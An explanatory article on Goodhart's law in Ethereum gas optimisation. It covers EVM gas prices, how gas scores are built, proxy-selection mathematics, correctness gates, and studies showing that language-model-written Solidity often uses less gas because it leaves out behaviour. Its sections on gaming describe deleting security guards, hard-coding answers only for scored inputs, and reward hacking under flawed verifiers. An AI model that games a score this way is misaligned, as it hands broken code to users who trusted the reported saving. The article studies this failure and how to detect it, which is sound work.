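# Goodhart's law and gas scores in code optimisation

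## What gas measures and what a gas score leaves out

Gas optimisation means rewriting programs on Ethereum and similar blockchains so that they cost less to run. Ethereum charges real money for every step a program executes, and measures the charge in a unit called gas. Compilers, search tools, language models and human contestants that try to reduce this charge are usually ranked by one number, the gas they save. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which tracked a goal tends to stop tracking it once people optimise the measure. Gas scores are convenient for studying the law because they are exact and reproducible, yet an entry can still score well by dropping something that somebody needed.

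### Contracts, the EVM and the price of a step

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain and run by transactions. Programmers usually write it in Solidity, and a compiler turns the source code into bytecode. Once a developer has deployed the bytecode, nobody can change it. The Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) executes it identically on every node of the network, since each node replays every transaction to agree with the others on the result.

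Bytecode is a string of small instructions called opcodes. Most take their arguments from the top of a stack of 256-bit numbers and put their result back there. A contract also has storage, a table of numbered slots whose contents stay on the chain between transactions. *Blockchain Superoptimizer* (Nagele and Schett, 2020) gives a small example of how gas charges add up. To compute 3 + (0 − x), a program can push 0, subtract, push 3 and add, which uses four opcodes at 3 gas each, or 12 gas. Pushing 3 and subtracting gives the same answer and uses only 6 gas.

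Without a charge for each step, one endless loop would tie up every node. Each transaction carries a limited amount of gas and stops when the gas runs out, so every execution ends and flooding the network costs the attacker money. Prices vary with the work each operation requires. Adding two numbers takes a processor almost no time, while reading a storage slot may mean searching a large database, and every node has to keep a newly filled slot or a newly deployed contract for as long as it exists.

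The table below lists the main gas charges on Ethereum's main network in December 2026. The constants come from the Ethereum Foundation's *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) Gas*, part of an executable specification of the protocol. The rows on writing to storage follow the rules in Ethereum's specification code.

| Operation | Gas |
|---|---|
| Add, subtract, compare, or push a constant | 3 |
| Multiply or divide | 5 |
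| Conditional jump | 10 |
| Read a storage slot, first access in the transaction | 2,100 |
| Read the same slot again | 100 |
| Write to an empty slot | 20,000, plus 2,100 on first access |
| Change a slot already in use | 2,900, plus 2,100 on first access |
| One byte of transaction data | 4 if the byte is zero, otherwise 16 |
| One byte of deployed code | 200 |
| Any transaction, before it does anything | 21,000 |
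| Creating a contract by transaction | 32,000 more |

Ethereum's Glamsterdam upgrade will raise the storage prices, but in late November 2026 it was still running only on test networks and had no date for the main network, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

Two details complicate the table a little. A second write to a slot that the same transaction has already changed costs only 100 gas, and a transaction that carries a lot of data but computes very little pays a higher minimum rate for the data. But the main pattern is that a first read from storage costs as much as 700 additions, so anyone trying to save gas looks at storage first.

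### What one guard costs

Take a contract that keeps a price and lets only its owner change it.

```solidity
contract Shop {
    uint256 price;    // storage slot 0
    address owner;    // storage slot 1

    function setPrice(uint256 newPrice) external {
        require(msg.sender == owner);
        price = newPrice;
    }
}
```

The `require` line is a guard. It compares the address that made the call with the stored owner, and if the two differ it cancels the call and undoes whatever the call had changed. Written as compactly as possible, a guard that passes executes these opcodes:

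| Opcode | Effect | Gas |
|---|---|---|
| PUSH1 | puts the slot number of `owner` on the stack | 3 |
| SLOAD | replaces the slot number with the slot's contents | 2,100 |
| CALLER | adds the caller's address | 2 |
| EQ | compares the two addresses | 3 |
| PUSH1 | adds the position of the rest of the function | 3 |
| JUMPI | jumps there if the addresses match | 10 |
| JUMPDEST | marks the landing point | 1 |
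| **Total** | | **2,122** |

Nearly all of the guard's gas goes to reading the owner's slot from storage. If an earlier step of the same transaction has already read that slot, the guard uses 122 gas. A guard that doesn't read storage, such as a check that the new price is not zero, uses about 20.

The rest of the function fetches the new price from the transaction data and writes it to slot 0, which uses 5,008 gas if the slot already holds a different price. The transaction uses another 21,000, and its data (four bytes that identify the function, then a 32-byte number, here 1,000) adds 216. The whole call uses 28,346 gas with the guard and 26,224 without it. A real compiler adds other instructions, for instance to find the right function, so measured figures would be slightly higher. Deleting the guard, which is one line, saves about 7.5% of the call's gas, or 30% of the gas that a programmer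 can influence.

The guard also adds 2,592 gas to deployment. It occupies 12 bytes of bytecode, including three that cancel the call and run only when the comparison fails. Each byte costs 200 gas to store and another 16 as data in the transaction that deploys the contract.

An optimiser works on two kinds of gas. Deployment gas is charged once, when a contract is put on the chain, and depends mostly on the length of the bytecode. Runtime gas is charged on each later call and depends on which opcodes the call executes. An optimiser can often reduce one by increasing the other. For example, a compiler can copy a short routine into the places that use it, so that the contract no longer has to jump to it. If the copying adds 50 bytes and saves 20 gas per call, the extra 10,800 gas at deployment is recovered after 540 calls.

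Gas is a quantity of work, though, and the sum of money somebody pays is something else:

$$\text{fee} = \text{gas used} \times \text{gas price}$$

The gas price is what the sender pays per unit of gas, and it moves with demand for space on the chain. Senders quote it in gwei, a billionth of an ether, which is Ethereum's currency. At 2 gwei the guarded call costs 56,692 gwei, or about 0.000057 ether, and at 20 gwei it costs ten times as much. Rewriting a contract changes only the amount of gas used, not the price, which is why researchers report savings in gas. A percentage saving in gas therefore doesn't show, by itself, whether the money saved is worth the effort.

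### Who does the optimising

An optimiser here is anything that searches for a version of a program that uses less gas. The most common kind is a compiler pass, a stage of compilation that applies fixed rewriting rules, such as deleting an instruction whose result is never used.

Nagele and Schett's tool, ebso, translates the effect of each opcode into logical formulas. A constraint solver then looks for any sequence of opcodes that ends in the same state as the original but uses less gas, and the search repeats with each improvement as the new target. Ebso found 19 savings in entries from a competition to write the bytecode that uses the least gas, even though people had already optimised those entries heavily. Some savings of this kind exist only because of how much gas the EVM charges for each opcode. Reading a contract's own address uses 2 gas and copying a number on the stack uses 3,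 so a program that needs the address twice uses less gas if it reads the address again instead of copying it.

Language-model agents read and rewrite the Solidity source. In *GasAgent* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2025), one agent matches a contract against a library of known wasteful patterns, a second proposes new ones, a third rewrites and tests the code, and a fourth manages the loop. *Improving Gas Efficiency in Smart Contracts* (Ruan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the findings of human auditors and combines a language model with conventional code analysis, saving an average of more than 900 gas per function.

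Some people reduce gas use for sport. They call it "gas golf", after the game in which the lowest score wins. In *Optimizor War* (2023), a ten-hour contest with six challenges, anyone who submitted a contract that used less gas than the current best took over its place on the board. One of the two $250 prizes went to whoever held places for the longest total time.

### The gas score

To rank optimisers one needs a gas score. For a contract $P$, and a chosen list of calls $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the usual form is

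$$S(P) = D(P) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} R(P, x_i)$$

where $D(P)$ is the deployment gas and $R(P, x_i)$ is the runtime gas of the $i$-th call. Lower is better. With several contracts one adds up their scores, and to report a percentage one divides the reduction by the original total. Many published figures keep only part of the formula. The headline result for GasAgent, an average saving of 9.97% on 100 real contracts, counts deployment gas alone.

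In *Beat a Formally Verified Compiler* (2026), a contest run by the crypto investment firm Paradigm, entrants modify a compiler. The organisers use it to compile a private set of contracts, then deploy each one and run a fixed set of transactions against it. The score is based only on the total gas used by the deployments and transactions. The starting compiler scored 90,698,381 on 22 July 2026, and by 30 July entrants had reduced the score by a third, to 60,779,473.

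The number of calls per deployment determines how much the score rewards short code relative to fast code. Paradigm's *How it works* points out that this ratio serves the same purpose as a setting in Solidity's compiler, where developers state how often they expect their code to run. The choice of calls on the list matters just as much. If the list for the shop contract consists of 100 price changes by the owner, deleting the guard improves the score by 2,592 + 100 × 2,122 = 214,792 gas.

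### What the score stands for

A gas score is a proxy for three goals, a measurable quantity used in place of what people actually want.

A gas score is partly meant to reflect lower fees for users. At a given gas price, the fee is proportional to the gas used, so the score tracks fees closely for calls that resemble the calls measured, but not for others. The score also combines deployment gas, which the developer pays for, with call gas, which users pay for. A percentage based on deployment gas alone is therefore very little help in estimating what users will save.

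Reducing the network's work is another reason to optimise gas use. Zheng and colleagues list it alongside cost, since contracts that use less gas leave the chain with more room for other activity. How far this is true depends on how well the price of each opcode matches the computing and storage it requires. Nagele and Schett note that setting these prices accurately is hard and has gone wrong in the past.

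The last goal, a better program, is the one the formula captures least. A developer who asks for an optimised contract expects it to do the same thing at a lower cost. $D$ and $R$ measure the cost, but no term measures whether the contract still does the same thing.

### What the formula leaves out

Removing the guard from the shop contract saves 2,122 gas per call without changing the results for the owner. The two versions differ only when someone else calls `setPrice`, which the guarded contract rejects and the unguarded one allows. This difference doesn't appear in a list of only the owner's calls.

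Adding a stranger's call to the list does not help much. On that call, the guarded contract stops before the expensive write and uses 23,341 gas, 2,883 less than the unguarded contract's 26,224. But this saving depends on how gas happens to be priced, and the score doesn't measure whether the stranger succeeded. With 100 calls from the owner and one from a stranger, the unguarded contract still scores better by a wide margin.

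Security involves more than this single check. Some code is useful only during an attack, such as a lock that prevents another contract from calling back in before the first call has finished. Such code uses gas every time it runs but doesn't change any result on a list of honest calls. The designers of these systems know that gas figures don't measure security. GasAgent runs a security audit and a consistency check on each rewritten contract as well as measuring its gas, and Paradigm accepts an entry only if a machine-checked proof of the compiler's correctness still goes through.

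A gas score doesn't measure readability either. Comments and variable names disappear in compilation, so a clear source file and an obscure one that produce the same bytecode get the same score. If the obscure one saves 3 gas, it scores better. Obscure code makes more work for the auditors, who must understand the contract before it goes on the chain because nobody can repair it there.

A gas score doesn't count the costs that an optimisation can impose on other people. Contracts commonly write log entries so that wallets and websites can follow what happens. An entry with one label and 32 bytes of data costs 1,006 gas. Removing it saves that amount on every call, but each service that relied on the log then has to reconstruct the information some other way, at its own expense.

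## Goodhart's law, and how to tell gaming from a real saving

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s many central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in circulation. There are several ways to measure a country's money supply, and each bank tended to choose the measure that had followed national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships with income had broken down, most severely for the measures that banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control. His encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) describes this as a humorous throwaway line, based on a few observations and no deeper theory.

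Compiler writers have targeted gas for years, and many of their savings are real. The most quoted version of Goodhart's law, written by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997, says that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That is too strong for gas. It is more useful to ask when and why a gas score stops tracking real savings.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can operate at once.

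Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. Any imperfect measure contains noise, so picking the highest measurement favours lucky noise as well as real quality. Gas readings are exact, but the calls on a scoring list are a sample of the calls people will make. Suppose the true savings of candidate rewrites are normally distributed with a variance of 4, and that sampling adds independent, normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. A rewrite that measures 5 points better than average is then, on average, 4 points better. The measurement overstates the winner's saving, but the winner still has the highest expected saving of the candidates.

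Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation leaves the range in which the measure tracked the goal. The shop contract's owner never changes, so a developer can make a real saving by putting the owner's address in the bytecode instead of in storage, which cuts the guard from 2,122 gas to 22. But apart from the transaction's fixed charges, the call now consists of the 22-gas guard and a 5,008-gas write, and the contract needs both. Further optimisation can remove almost nothing except things that somebody wants. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, compares this to extrapolating beyond the data and notes that such a sharp change is harder to anticipate than regressional error.

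Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on a measure that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Suppose careful programmers write contracts that use little gas and also have few bugs. A buyer who compares contracts will find that those using less gas tend to have fewer bugs. But lowering a contract's gas use doesn't make its programmer more careful, so the bugs remain and the buyer can no longer rely on low gas as a sign of quality. An optimiser can also lower the score without saving gas overall, for instance by moving a step from the scored function into another that users have to call afterwards.

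Adversarial Goodhart requires someone with a goal of their own. A contestant who wants the prize and knows the list of calls can write a contract that recognises those calls and handles nothing else properly. Gas-golf contests encourage this because the prize depends only on the gas score. Manheim and Garrabrant compare incentives of this kind to the story, possibly a legend, that officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them.

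The remedies differ too. Scoring more calls reduces the noise behind regressional Goodhart, but it doesn't help with the shop contract, which has no real savings left. Keeping the calls secret makes them harder for a contestant to recognise, but a search program can delete guards without access to the list.

### Why the tails matter

A simple model shows how bad the damage can get. Let $M$ be the saving that the score measures, $G$ the real benefit, and $\xi$ the discrepancy between them:

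$$M = G + \xi$$

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, keep only the top fraction $\alpha$ of candidates ranked by $M$ and work out what happens to $G$ as $\alpha$ shrinks. For most of their results, they assume that $\xi$ is independent of $G$. The answer then depends on the upper tail of $\xi$, that is, how quickly very large discrepancies become rare.

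If $G$ and $\xi$ both follow a bell curve, huge discrepancies are so rare that a very high $M$ nearly always needs a high $G$ as well. Harder selection keeps finding better candidates. Among the survivors the correlation between $M$ and $G$ does fade, but very slowly. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's estimate it stays useful as long as

$$\alpha > e^{-1/(2\varepsilon^2)}, \qquad \varepsilon^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\xi)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)}$$

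If the discrepancy varies a quarter as much as the goal ($\varepsilon = 0.25$), one can select roughly the best 1 in 3,000 before the discrepancy becomes a concern.

If the goal has an upper limit and $\xi$ follows an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat thicker tail, then past a certain threshold, selecting harder only selects for larger $\xi$. $M$ keeps rising while the average $G$ stays flat. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart.

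Under a power law, very large discrepancies are much more common, and the average $G$ rises at first and then falls. This is because once $\xi$ has passed some large value $x$, its expected overshoot is proportional to $x$. A candidate with a low $G$ needs a larger $\xi$ to pass the threshold, so it tends to overshoot by more and finish with a higher $M$ than better candidates do. Among the survivors, $M$ and $G$ are then negatively correlated, which is strong Goodhart. A high correlation at the start offers little protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for thick tails is that a correlation of 0.99 justifies selecting the top 14% and no fewer, and that selecting the top 1% safely requires 0.99995.

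Even so, independence limits the harm. A candidate with a higher $G$ is at least as likely to pass the threshold, so selection can't do worse on average than choosing at random. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with thick-tailed independent errors, the gains from selection disappear as the threshold rises, and the average benefit falls back towards the unselected average.

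For gas, independence is the wrong assumption. Deleting a needed check raises the measured saving and lowers the real benefit in the same stroke, so the discrepancy is largest where the goal is lowest. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption and work through two cases. In one, $G$ and $\xi$ follow a joint bell curve with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. Provided $a$ is larger than $b$, the goal keeps growing with the threshold $m$:

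$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m$$

The correlation among survivors still goes to zero, but since the goal doesn't suffer, Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart.

In their other case $\xi$ has a power-law tail and tends to be large when $G$ is small. The goal then falls towards zero, the lowest value it can take in that model:

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{k-1}$$

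Here $\eta$ is the smallest possible discrepancy, and a larger $k$ means a thinner tail. Doubling the threshold divides the average benefit by 8 if $k = 4$ and by 32 if $k = 6$. The thinner tail therefore does more damage, the opposite of what one would expect from the independent case. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Whether or Where?* for bell-curve errors. These are harmless when independent, but hard selection can end below random choice if the errors vary most among the worst candidates. To predict the damage, one therefore has to know which candidates have the large discrepancies as well as how thick the tail is.

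### A worked example

In this illustrative example, an optimiser proposes many rewrites of a contract. Of the rewrites, 95% are sound and save 5% of the gas on average. The other 5% drop a check that the contract needs and save 12% on average. In both groups, the savings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Savings of this size are realistic, since *RAGas* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports reductions of up to 11% on deployed contracts.

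If we also assume that losing the check does as much harm as a 50-point saving does good, then $\xi$ is 0 for a sound rewrite and 50 for a broken one.

| Rewrites kept | Share of all candidates | Broken share | Average measured saving | Average real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 5% | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Saving above 5% | 52% | 9% | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| Saving above 12% | 3.4% | 73% | 14.0 | −22 |
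| Saving above 15% | 0.8% | 95% | 16.5 | −31 |

Discarding the half of the rewrites with the smallest savings helps a little. Keeping only those with the largest savings does severe harm, even though the optimiser produces no more broken rewrites than before, because each extra point of saving multiplies the odds that a rewrite is broken by about 2.2. $\xi$ takes only two values, so it has no long tail, and the harm comes entirely from the link between dropping the check and saving gas.

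Most optimisers keep the best-scoring candidate they find instead of setting a threshold. The more rewrites they search, the more likely that candidate is to be broken. The chance is about 32% with 10 rewrites, 86% with 100 and 99% with 1,000. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar general result. Under its assumptions, a weak enough optimiser improves on the status quo by following an imperfect proxy, but a strong enough one causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal.

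This can happen even if broken rewrites save less on average than sound ones. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) study language models that draw many answers to a problem and keep the one with the highest score. The result depends on whether the best correct answer outscores the best incorrect one. If scores follow a bell curve in each group, the group with the wider spread eventually wins as more answers are drawn, even if its average is lower. Suppose broken rewrites saved only 2% on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and sound ones still saved 5%, with a standard deviation of 3. A saving of 14% is three standard deviations above the mean in both groups, and about one rewrite in 740 gets that far. With equal numbers of each kind, the winner of a small search is probably sound and the winner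 among many thousands is probably broken, so a developer who tried the optimiser on a few dozen candidates would see nothing wrong.

Real scores show some of this pattern. Yano and colleagues found that scoring models gave correct answers higher scores on average, while the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. Gui and colleagues tested 65 pairings of a scoring model with one of five tasks. In six pairings, the top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than the average answer, and all six involved the same set of programming problems. The scores in both studies were learned estimates of quality, not gas readings, so the results are weak evidence of how often gas optimisers fail. They do suggest that such failures are uncommon overall and that code is a likely place to find them.

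### Three ways a better score can mislead

In a real saving, somebody's costs fall and nobody loses anything they needed. A better gas score can also mean one of these:

- an empty saving, where the score improves but no cost that anyone actually pays goes down;
- a trade, where a real cost falls but the program loses some other property, such as readability or a margin of safety;
- a broken program, which no longer does its job for some input, caller or starting state.

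*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly, as optimising a measure correlated with the true goal and achieving less of that goal than a baseline does. With the original contract as the baseline, a broken program will usually qualify. An empty saving won't, because it leaves no one worse off, but it is still gaming in the ordinary sense, since the score went up and nothing improved. A trade is a normal engineering decision if the people who bear the loss know about it and accept it, but it is gaming if they only ever see the gas figure.

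The categories are harder to apply than they look, because the same edit can fall into any of them.

Deleting dead code, meaning code that no call can reach, is one of the safest optimisations. It saves up to 216 gas per byte at deployment and usually nothing per call, so only the developer benefits. If the contract is already on the chain and nobody plans to deploy it again, the developer gains nothing either. The bigger risk is deleting code that only seems dead. An emergency withdrawal function that nobody has called in three years looks dead in usage records, but removing it breaks the contract.

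Removing an overflow check is harder to classify. A Solidity number has at most 256 bits, and adding 1 to the largest one wraps round to zero. Current versions of Solidity therefore check additions by default and cancel the call if the result doesn't fit, though programmers can switch the check off for a marked stretch of code. The check takes at least a comparison and a conditional jump, or 16 gas. If a loop runs while a counter $i$ is less than some number $n$, then inside the loop $i + 1 \le n$. Since $n$ fits in 256 bits, adding 1 to the counter can't overflow, and removing the check is a real saving on every turn of the loop.

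Suppose instead that the addition credits a payment to an account, and the developer believes it can't overflow because the token's total supply is capped. That is true if every function that creates tokens respects the cap, but if one doesn't, an account's balance could wrap round to almost zero. The gas saved is the same as in the loop, and the tests probably pass in both cases. The only difference is what the developer knows. Until somebody proves that the addition can't overflow, removing the check trades safety for gas, and if the developer is wrong, the program is broken.

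Removing an overflow check to save gas is usually not worth the risk. Saving 16 gas on each of a million calls, at 20 gwei per unit of gas, is worth 0.32 ether. If an overflow could cost users 1,000 ether, the saving outweighs the expected loss only if the chance of an overflow is below 0.032%.

Hard-coding an answer is legitimate if the answer is right for every input the function accepts and every state the contract may be in. Compilers do it routinely. If a contract adds up the numbers from 1 to 100 on every call, replacing the sum with 5,050 is a real saving. A table of answers is also fine if it covers every accepted input, although a large table makes the contract more expensive to deploy. If the table covers only the inputs on the scoring list, the program is broken. Copying an exchange rate into the code also breaks the program, because the rate is right on the day of the test and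 wrong later.

### Correctness as a constraint

Many engineers would say that the gas score is fine as it is. They would argue that the optimiser can target gas alone, as long as any rewrite that changes what the contract does is rejected.

The argument relies on the difference between an objective and a constraint. An objective is a quantity to push as far as possible, and a gain in one part of it can pay for a loss in another. A constraint is a condition that every candidate has to meet, whatever else it achieves. For an original program $P$, a rewrite $P'$ and a gas score $S$, the engineers are asking for

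$$\min_{P'} \; S(P') \quad \text{subject to} \quad P' \equiv P$$

where $\equiv$ stands for semantic equivalence: the same observable behaviour on every input and starting state, gas use aside. Compare a contest that adds a penalty of 100,000 gas to the score for each failed test. Deleting the shop contract's guard saves 214,792 gas on a list of 100 calls by the owner. If one test catches the deletion, the entrant pays the penalty and still comes out 114,792 gas ahead. Under a constraint the entry is simply out.

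The engineers are right that the constraint is what prevents gaming, because a narrow score doesn't prevent it on its own. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) examined when raising a proxy can never lower the true goal. A proxy that leaves out terms of the goal, as a gas score does, usually doesn't guarantee this. They prove that if the optimiser may choose any policy, including random mixtures, such a guarantee is possible only when the proxy or the goal is constant. A constraint helps by shrinking the set of programs the optimiser can choose from.

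But the constraint has to be very good. Suppose a correctness gate, a pass-or-fail check that runs before the gas count, catches 99% of the broken rewrites in the worked example and passes all the sound ones. Only about 1 in 1,900 of the rewrites that pass is then broken, but the share is 16% among those that save more than 15% and 62% among those that save more than 18%. These figures assume that the gate misses broken rewrites at random. An optimiser with many attempts can raise them by settling on whatever kind of broken rewrite the gate misses.

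The optimiser's own results won't reveal the problem either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies language models trained on answers that an automatic checker marks as right or wrong. It shows that reward can rise while correctness falls, and that the feedback available during training is not, in general, enough to detect the wrong answers the checker accepts, so finding them takes separate audits.

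Some gates in use are far weaker than 99%. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) concludes that four language models can produce functionally equivalent contracts that use less gas. Its evidence for equivalence is textual similarity to experts' solutions and middling ratings from a language model acting as judge. Textual similarity can miss a deleted `require` line, because removing it barely changes the contract's text.

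To support the engineers' argument, the constraint would have to cover every starting state and every caller, including callers who are trying to steal. Its definition of behaviour would have to include everything that anyone relies on: returned values, stored data, payments, log entries, calls to other contracts, and the cases in which the contract refuses to act. An optimiser could remove anything left off that list without violating the constraint. A machine-checked proof can establish equivalence for every input, but only under the written definition of behaviour.

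The original contract may not be the right standard either. An equivalent version must keep any bug in the original. It must also keep writing a log entry that nobody has ever read, even though removing it would be a welcome saving. Somebody therefore still has to decide what the contract is meant to do.

Even a perfect equivalence check rules out only broken programs, so empty savings and trades can pass it. A compiled contract typically finds the requested function by comparing the request with one function after another, at about 22 gas per comparison. Moving the scored function to the front of the list saves it about 22 gas for each function it moves ahead of, and adds about 22 gas to every call to those functions. The results stay the same, but whether users as a whole pay less depends on how often they call each function, which equivalence checks don't measure.

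## Programs that cost less because they do less

The easiest way for a program to break while its gas score improves is to leave something out. Suppose a contract does two jobs for 30,000 gas, and a new version does only one of them, for 24,000. The measured saving is 20%, the same as if the new version did both jobs a fifth more cheaply. Any measured saving is a sum of three terms:

$$\text{saving} = \text{same behaviour at lower cost} + \text{behaviour left out} - \text{behaviour added}$$

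A gas reading gives only the total. To find the separate terms, somebody has to compare what the two versions do.

Language models make it a practical worry that code will use less gas because it does less. A compiler pass applies a fixed rule that its developers have thought through. A model writes or rewrites whole functions, and it can drop a line for no particular reason. *SmartEval* (2026), a benchmark of contracts that models wrote from plain-language specifications, reports missing logic in 35.3% of the lower-scoring contracts.

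### Generated functions and their human originals

*Beyond Code Similarity* (Salzano, Scalabrino and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed figures on omission and gas together. The study randomly sampled 500 Solidity functions from real projects, each with a description of at least eight words, and asked four language models to write each function from its description. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder-v2, which are now at least two years old and much weaker than current ones. The prompt asked for secure, gas-efficient code. In a second round, the prompt also included up to five similar functions from other contracts.

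A function won't run on its own because it refers to stored variables that it doesn't define. Salzano and colleagues therefore wrapped each function in a small contract and had another language model write code to set the variables' starting values. For example, unsigned integers started at 1 and booleans at true. Of the 500 original functions, 198 compiled when wrapped this way.

Each function then got up to 12 test inputs: one with every number at its minimum, one with every number at its maximum, and ten random ones. A call counted as a match if the original and the generated function returned the same values or failed in the same way.

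| Model | Functions tested | Calls that matched | Functions that matched on every call | Mean gas, all functions | Mean gas, functions that matched on at least 75% of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59 | 20.8% | 8.5% | 28,861 | 32,703 |
| GPT-4o with examples | 101 | 29.0% | 19.8% | 26,595 | 29,295 |
| CodeLlama | 136 | 22.3% | 7.4% | 27,858 | 29,155 |
| CodeLlama with examples | 137 | 23.6% | 9.5% | 25,929 | 27,426 |
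| DeepSeek | 140 | 21.7% | 7.9% | 26,734 | 27,155 |
| DeepSeek with examples | 143 | 45.2% | 23.1% | 25,643 | 28,253 |
| Gemini | 11 | 25.6% | 9.1% | 21,909 | 24,982 |
| Gemini with examples | 130 | 37.0% | 13.8% | 24,871 | 27,857 |
| Human programmers | 198 | | | 34,637 | |

Without examples, between 21% and 26% of calls matched, and the 26% figure comes from only 11 functions. Yet the generated functions used 17% to 37% less gas on average than the human-written ones. Ranking by runtime gas alone would have placed all four models above the human programmers.

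Nobody selected these functions by their gas use, so this isn't gaming yet. A function with a missing line gets the same low gas reading whether the model omitted the line by mistake or on purpose. The problem starts when a developer asks for several versions and keeps the one that uses the least gas.

It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from omission. Salzano and colleagues think the models often leave out validation, the checks that reject bad input. Their complexity measure, which counts the points at which a function can branch, is consistent with this. It averages about 2.5 for the generated functions and 3.1 for the originals. But they also counted `require` statements and found no significant difference in six of the eight set-ups, and only small differences in the other two. In one of their examples, the model added a sensible check that the human programmer had left out,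 requiring a new price to be above zero.

Missing validation is also unlikely to be the main cause, because checks use little gas. Even a check that reads a new storage slot, like the shop contract's guard, uses only about 2,120 gas, while the smallest gap without examples, GPT-4o's, is almost 5,800 gas per call. A model would have to drop nearly three such checks from every function to save that much. Leaving out one storage write usually saves at least 5,000 gas, so missing writes, or missing calls to functions that write, are a more likely cause.

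Some of the gap may come from failed calls. Every Ethereum transaction uses at least 21,000 gas, but in all eight set-ups the lowest average for a generated function is below that, and in one it is 2,231.92. Most functions had 12 inputs, and 2,231.92 is one-twelfth of 26,783, a normal amount for a single successful call. The likeliest explanation is that failed calls were averaged in as zeros, which would make a function that rejects almost every call appear to use the least gas. The human-written functions show no sign of this, since their lowest figure is 21,424.

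Missing behaviour doesn't explain all of the gas savings. Functions that matched the original on at least 75% of calls, shown in the last column of the table, also used less gas than the human average. They used more than the full set in all eight set-ups, as one would expect if some of the savings came from missing behaviour. When only these functions are counted, GPT-4o's saving relative to the human average falls from 17% to 6%, while DeepSeek's barely changes, from 23% to 22%.

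Even this comparison favours the models, because the human average still includes the long, expensive functions that models seldom get right. It is fairer to compare each generated function with its own original. *SolEval* (2025), another benchmark of generated Solidity, does this and counts gas only for functions that passed the tests for every model in the comparison. This rule probably leaves mostly easy functions.

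### A missing check that tests can overlook

One of Salzano and colleagues' examples is a function called `setMtdAmount`, with which a contract's owner changes a stored amount. In shortened form, the human version is:

```solidity
function setMtdAmount(uint256 x) public onlyOwner {
    require(x > 0);
    require(mtdAmount != x);   // not in GPT-4o's version
    mtdAmount = x;
    updatePrices();            // not in GPT-4o's version
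}
```

GPT-4o kept the owner's guard and the check for zero. It dropped the call that recalculates the prices and the check that the new amount differs from the stored one.

Dropping the check saves only about 22 gas, because the check reads the same slot that the next line writes to, and the 2,100 gas for first access is charged either way. Dropping `updatePrices` saves around 5,000 gas if the function changes even one stored price. It also does more harm, because the contract keeps using old prices after the owner has changed the amount.

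The small check can even save gas, and Ruan and colleagues list it as a gas-saving pattern because it avoids writing a value that is already there. Here it also stops the function before `updatePrices` runs. An optimiser would add the check if the calls used to score it often repeated the stored amount, and would delete it if they never did.

To catch the missing check, a test has to send the amount that is already stored:

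| Stored amount | New amount | Human version | GPT-4o's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | refuses | refuses |
| 1 | the largest 256-bit number | accepts | accepts |
| 1 | a random 256-bit number | accepts | accepts |
| 1 | 1 | refuses | accepts |

A random 256-bit number has a 1 in $2^{256}$ chance of equalling the stored amount, so running more random tests is very unlikely to produce a match. The boundary that matters here is the stored amount. Standard boundary tests usually miss it because they use the extremes of the argument, 0 and the largest number, where programs often fail.

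A test can expose the missing check by luck. Salzano and colleagues mention 1 among their example inputs, and their contracts start with the amount at 1, so sending 1 first would reveal the difference. If the largest number came first, both versions would have stored it by then, and both would accept 1. A dependable test controls the state as well as the input, by storing an amount and then sending the same amount again.

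The missing `updatePrices` is harder to catch with this kind of test, because `setMtdAmount` returns nothing and Salzano and colleagues compare only returned values and failures. The two versions therefore match on any call that both accept, even if their prices differ. A version that accepted the new amount without storing anything would also match, and it would save another 5,000 gas.

Comparing the contents of storage after each call would reveal both problems but also reject legitimate optimisations that pack the same data into fewer slots. A better test calls `setMtdAmount` and then calls whatever function uses the prices.

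### How far more testing helps

If two versions differ on a share $p$ of the possible inputs, the chance that $n$ independent random tests all miss the difference is

$$(1-p)^n$$

For $n$ tests to have a 95% chance of catching a difference, the share $p$ of inputs it affects must be at least about $3/n$, or about 3% with 100 tests and 0.03% with 10,000. Attackers choose their inputs, so a difference that affects a far smaller share can still matter.

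Fuzzers, which generate test inputs automatically, improve these odds by reusing numbers from the code or from earlier calls. They can also make many calls in a row, so that the state changes as it would in use. *SolBehave* (2026), a benchmark of generated contracts, uses the fuzzer Echidna this way, with up to 10,000 calls to each function in sequences of 20. It compares the two versions by whether each call succeeds and what it returns. If the fuzzer sends the same amount twice in a row, it will catch the missing check in `setMtdAmount`.

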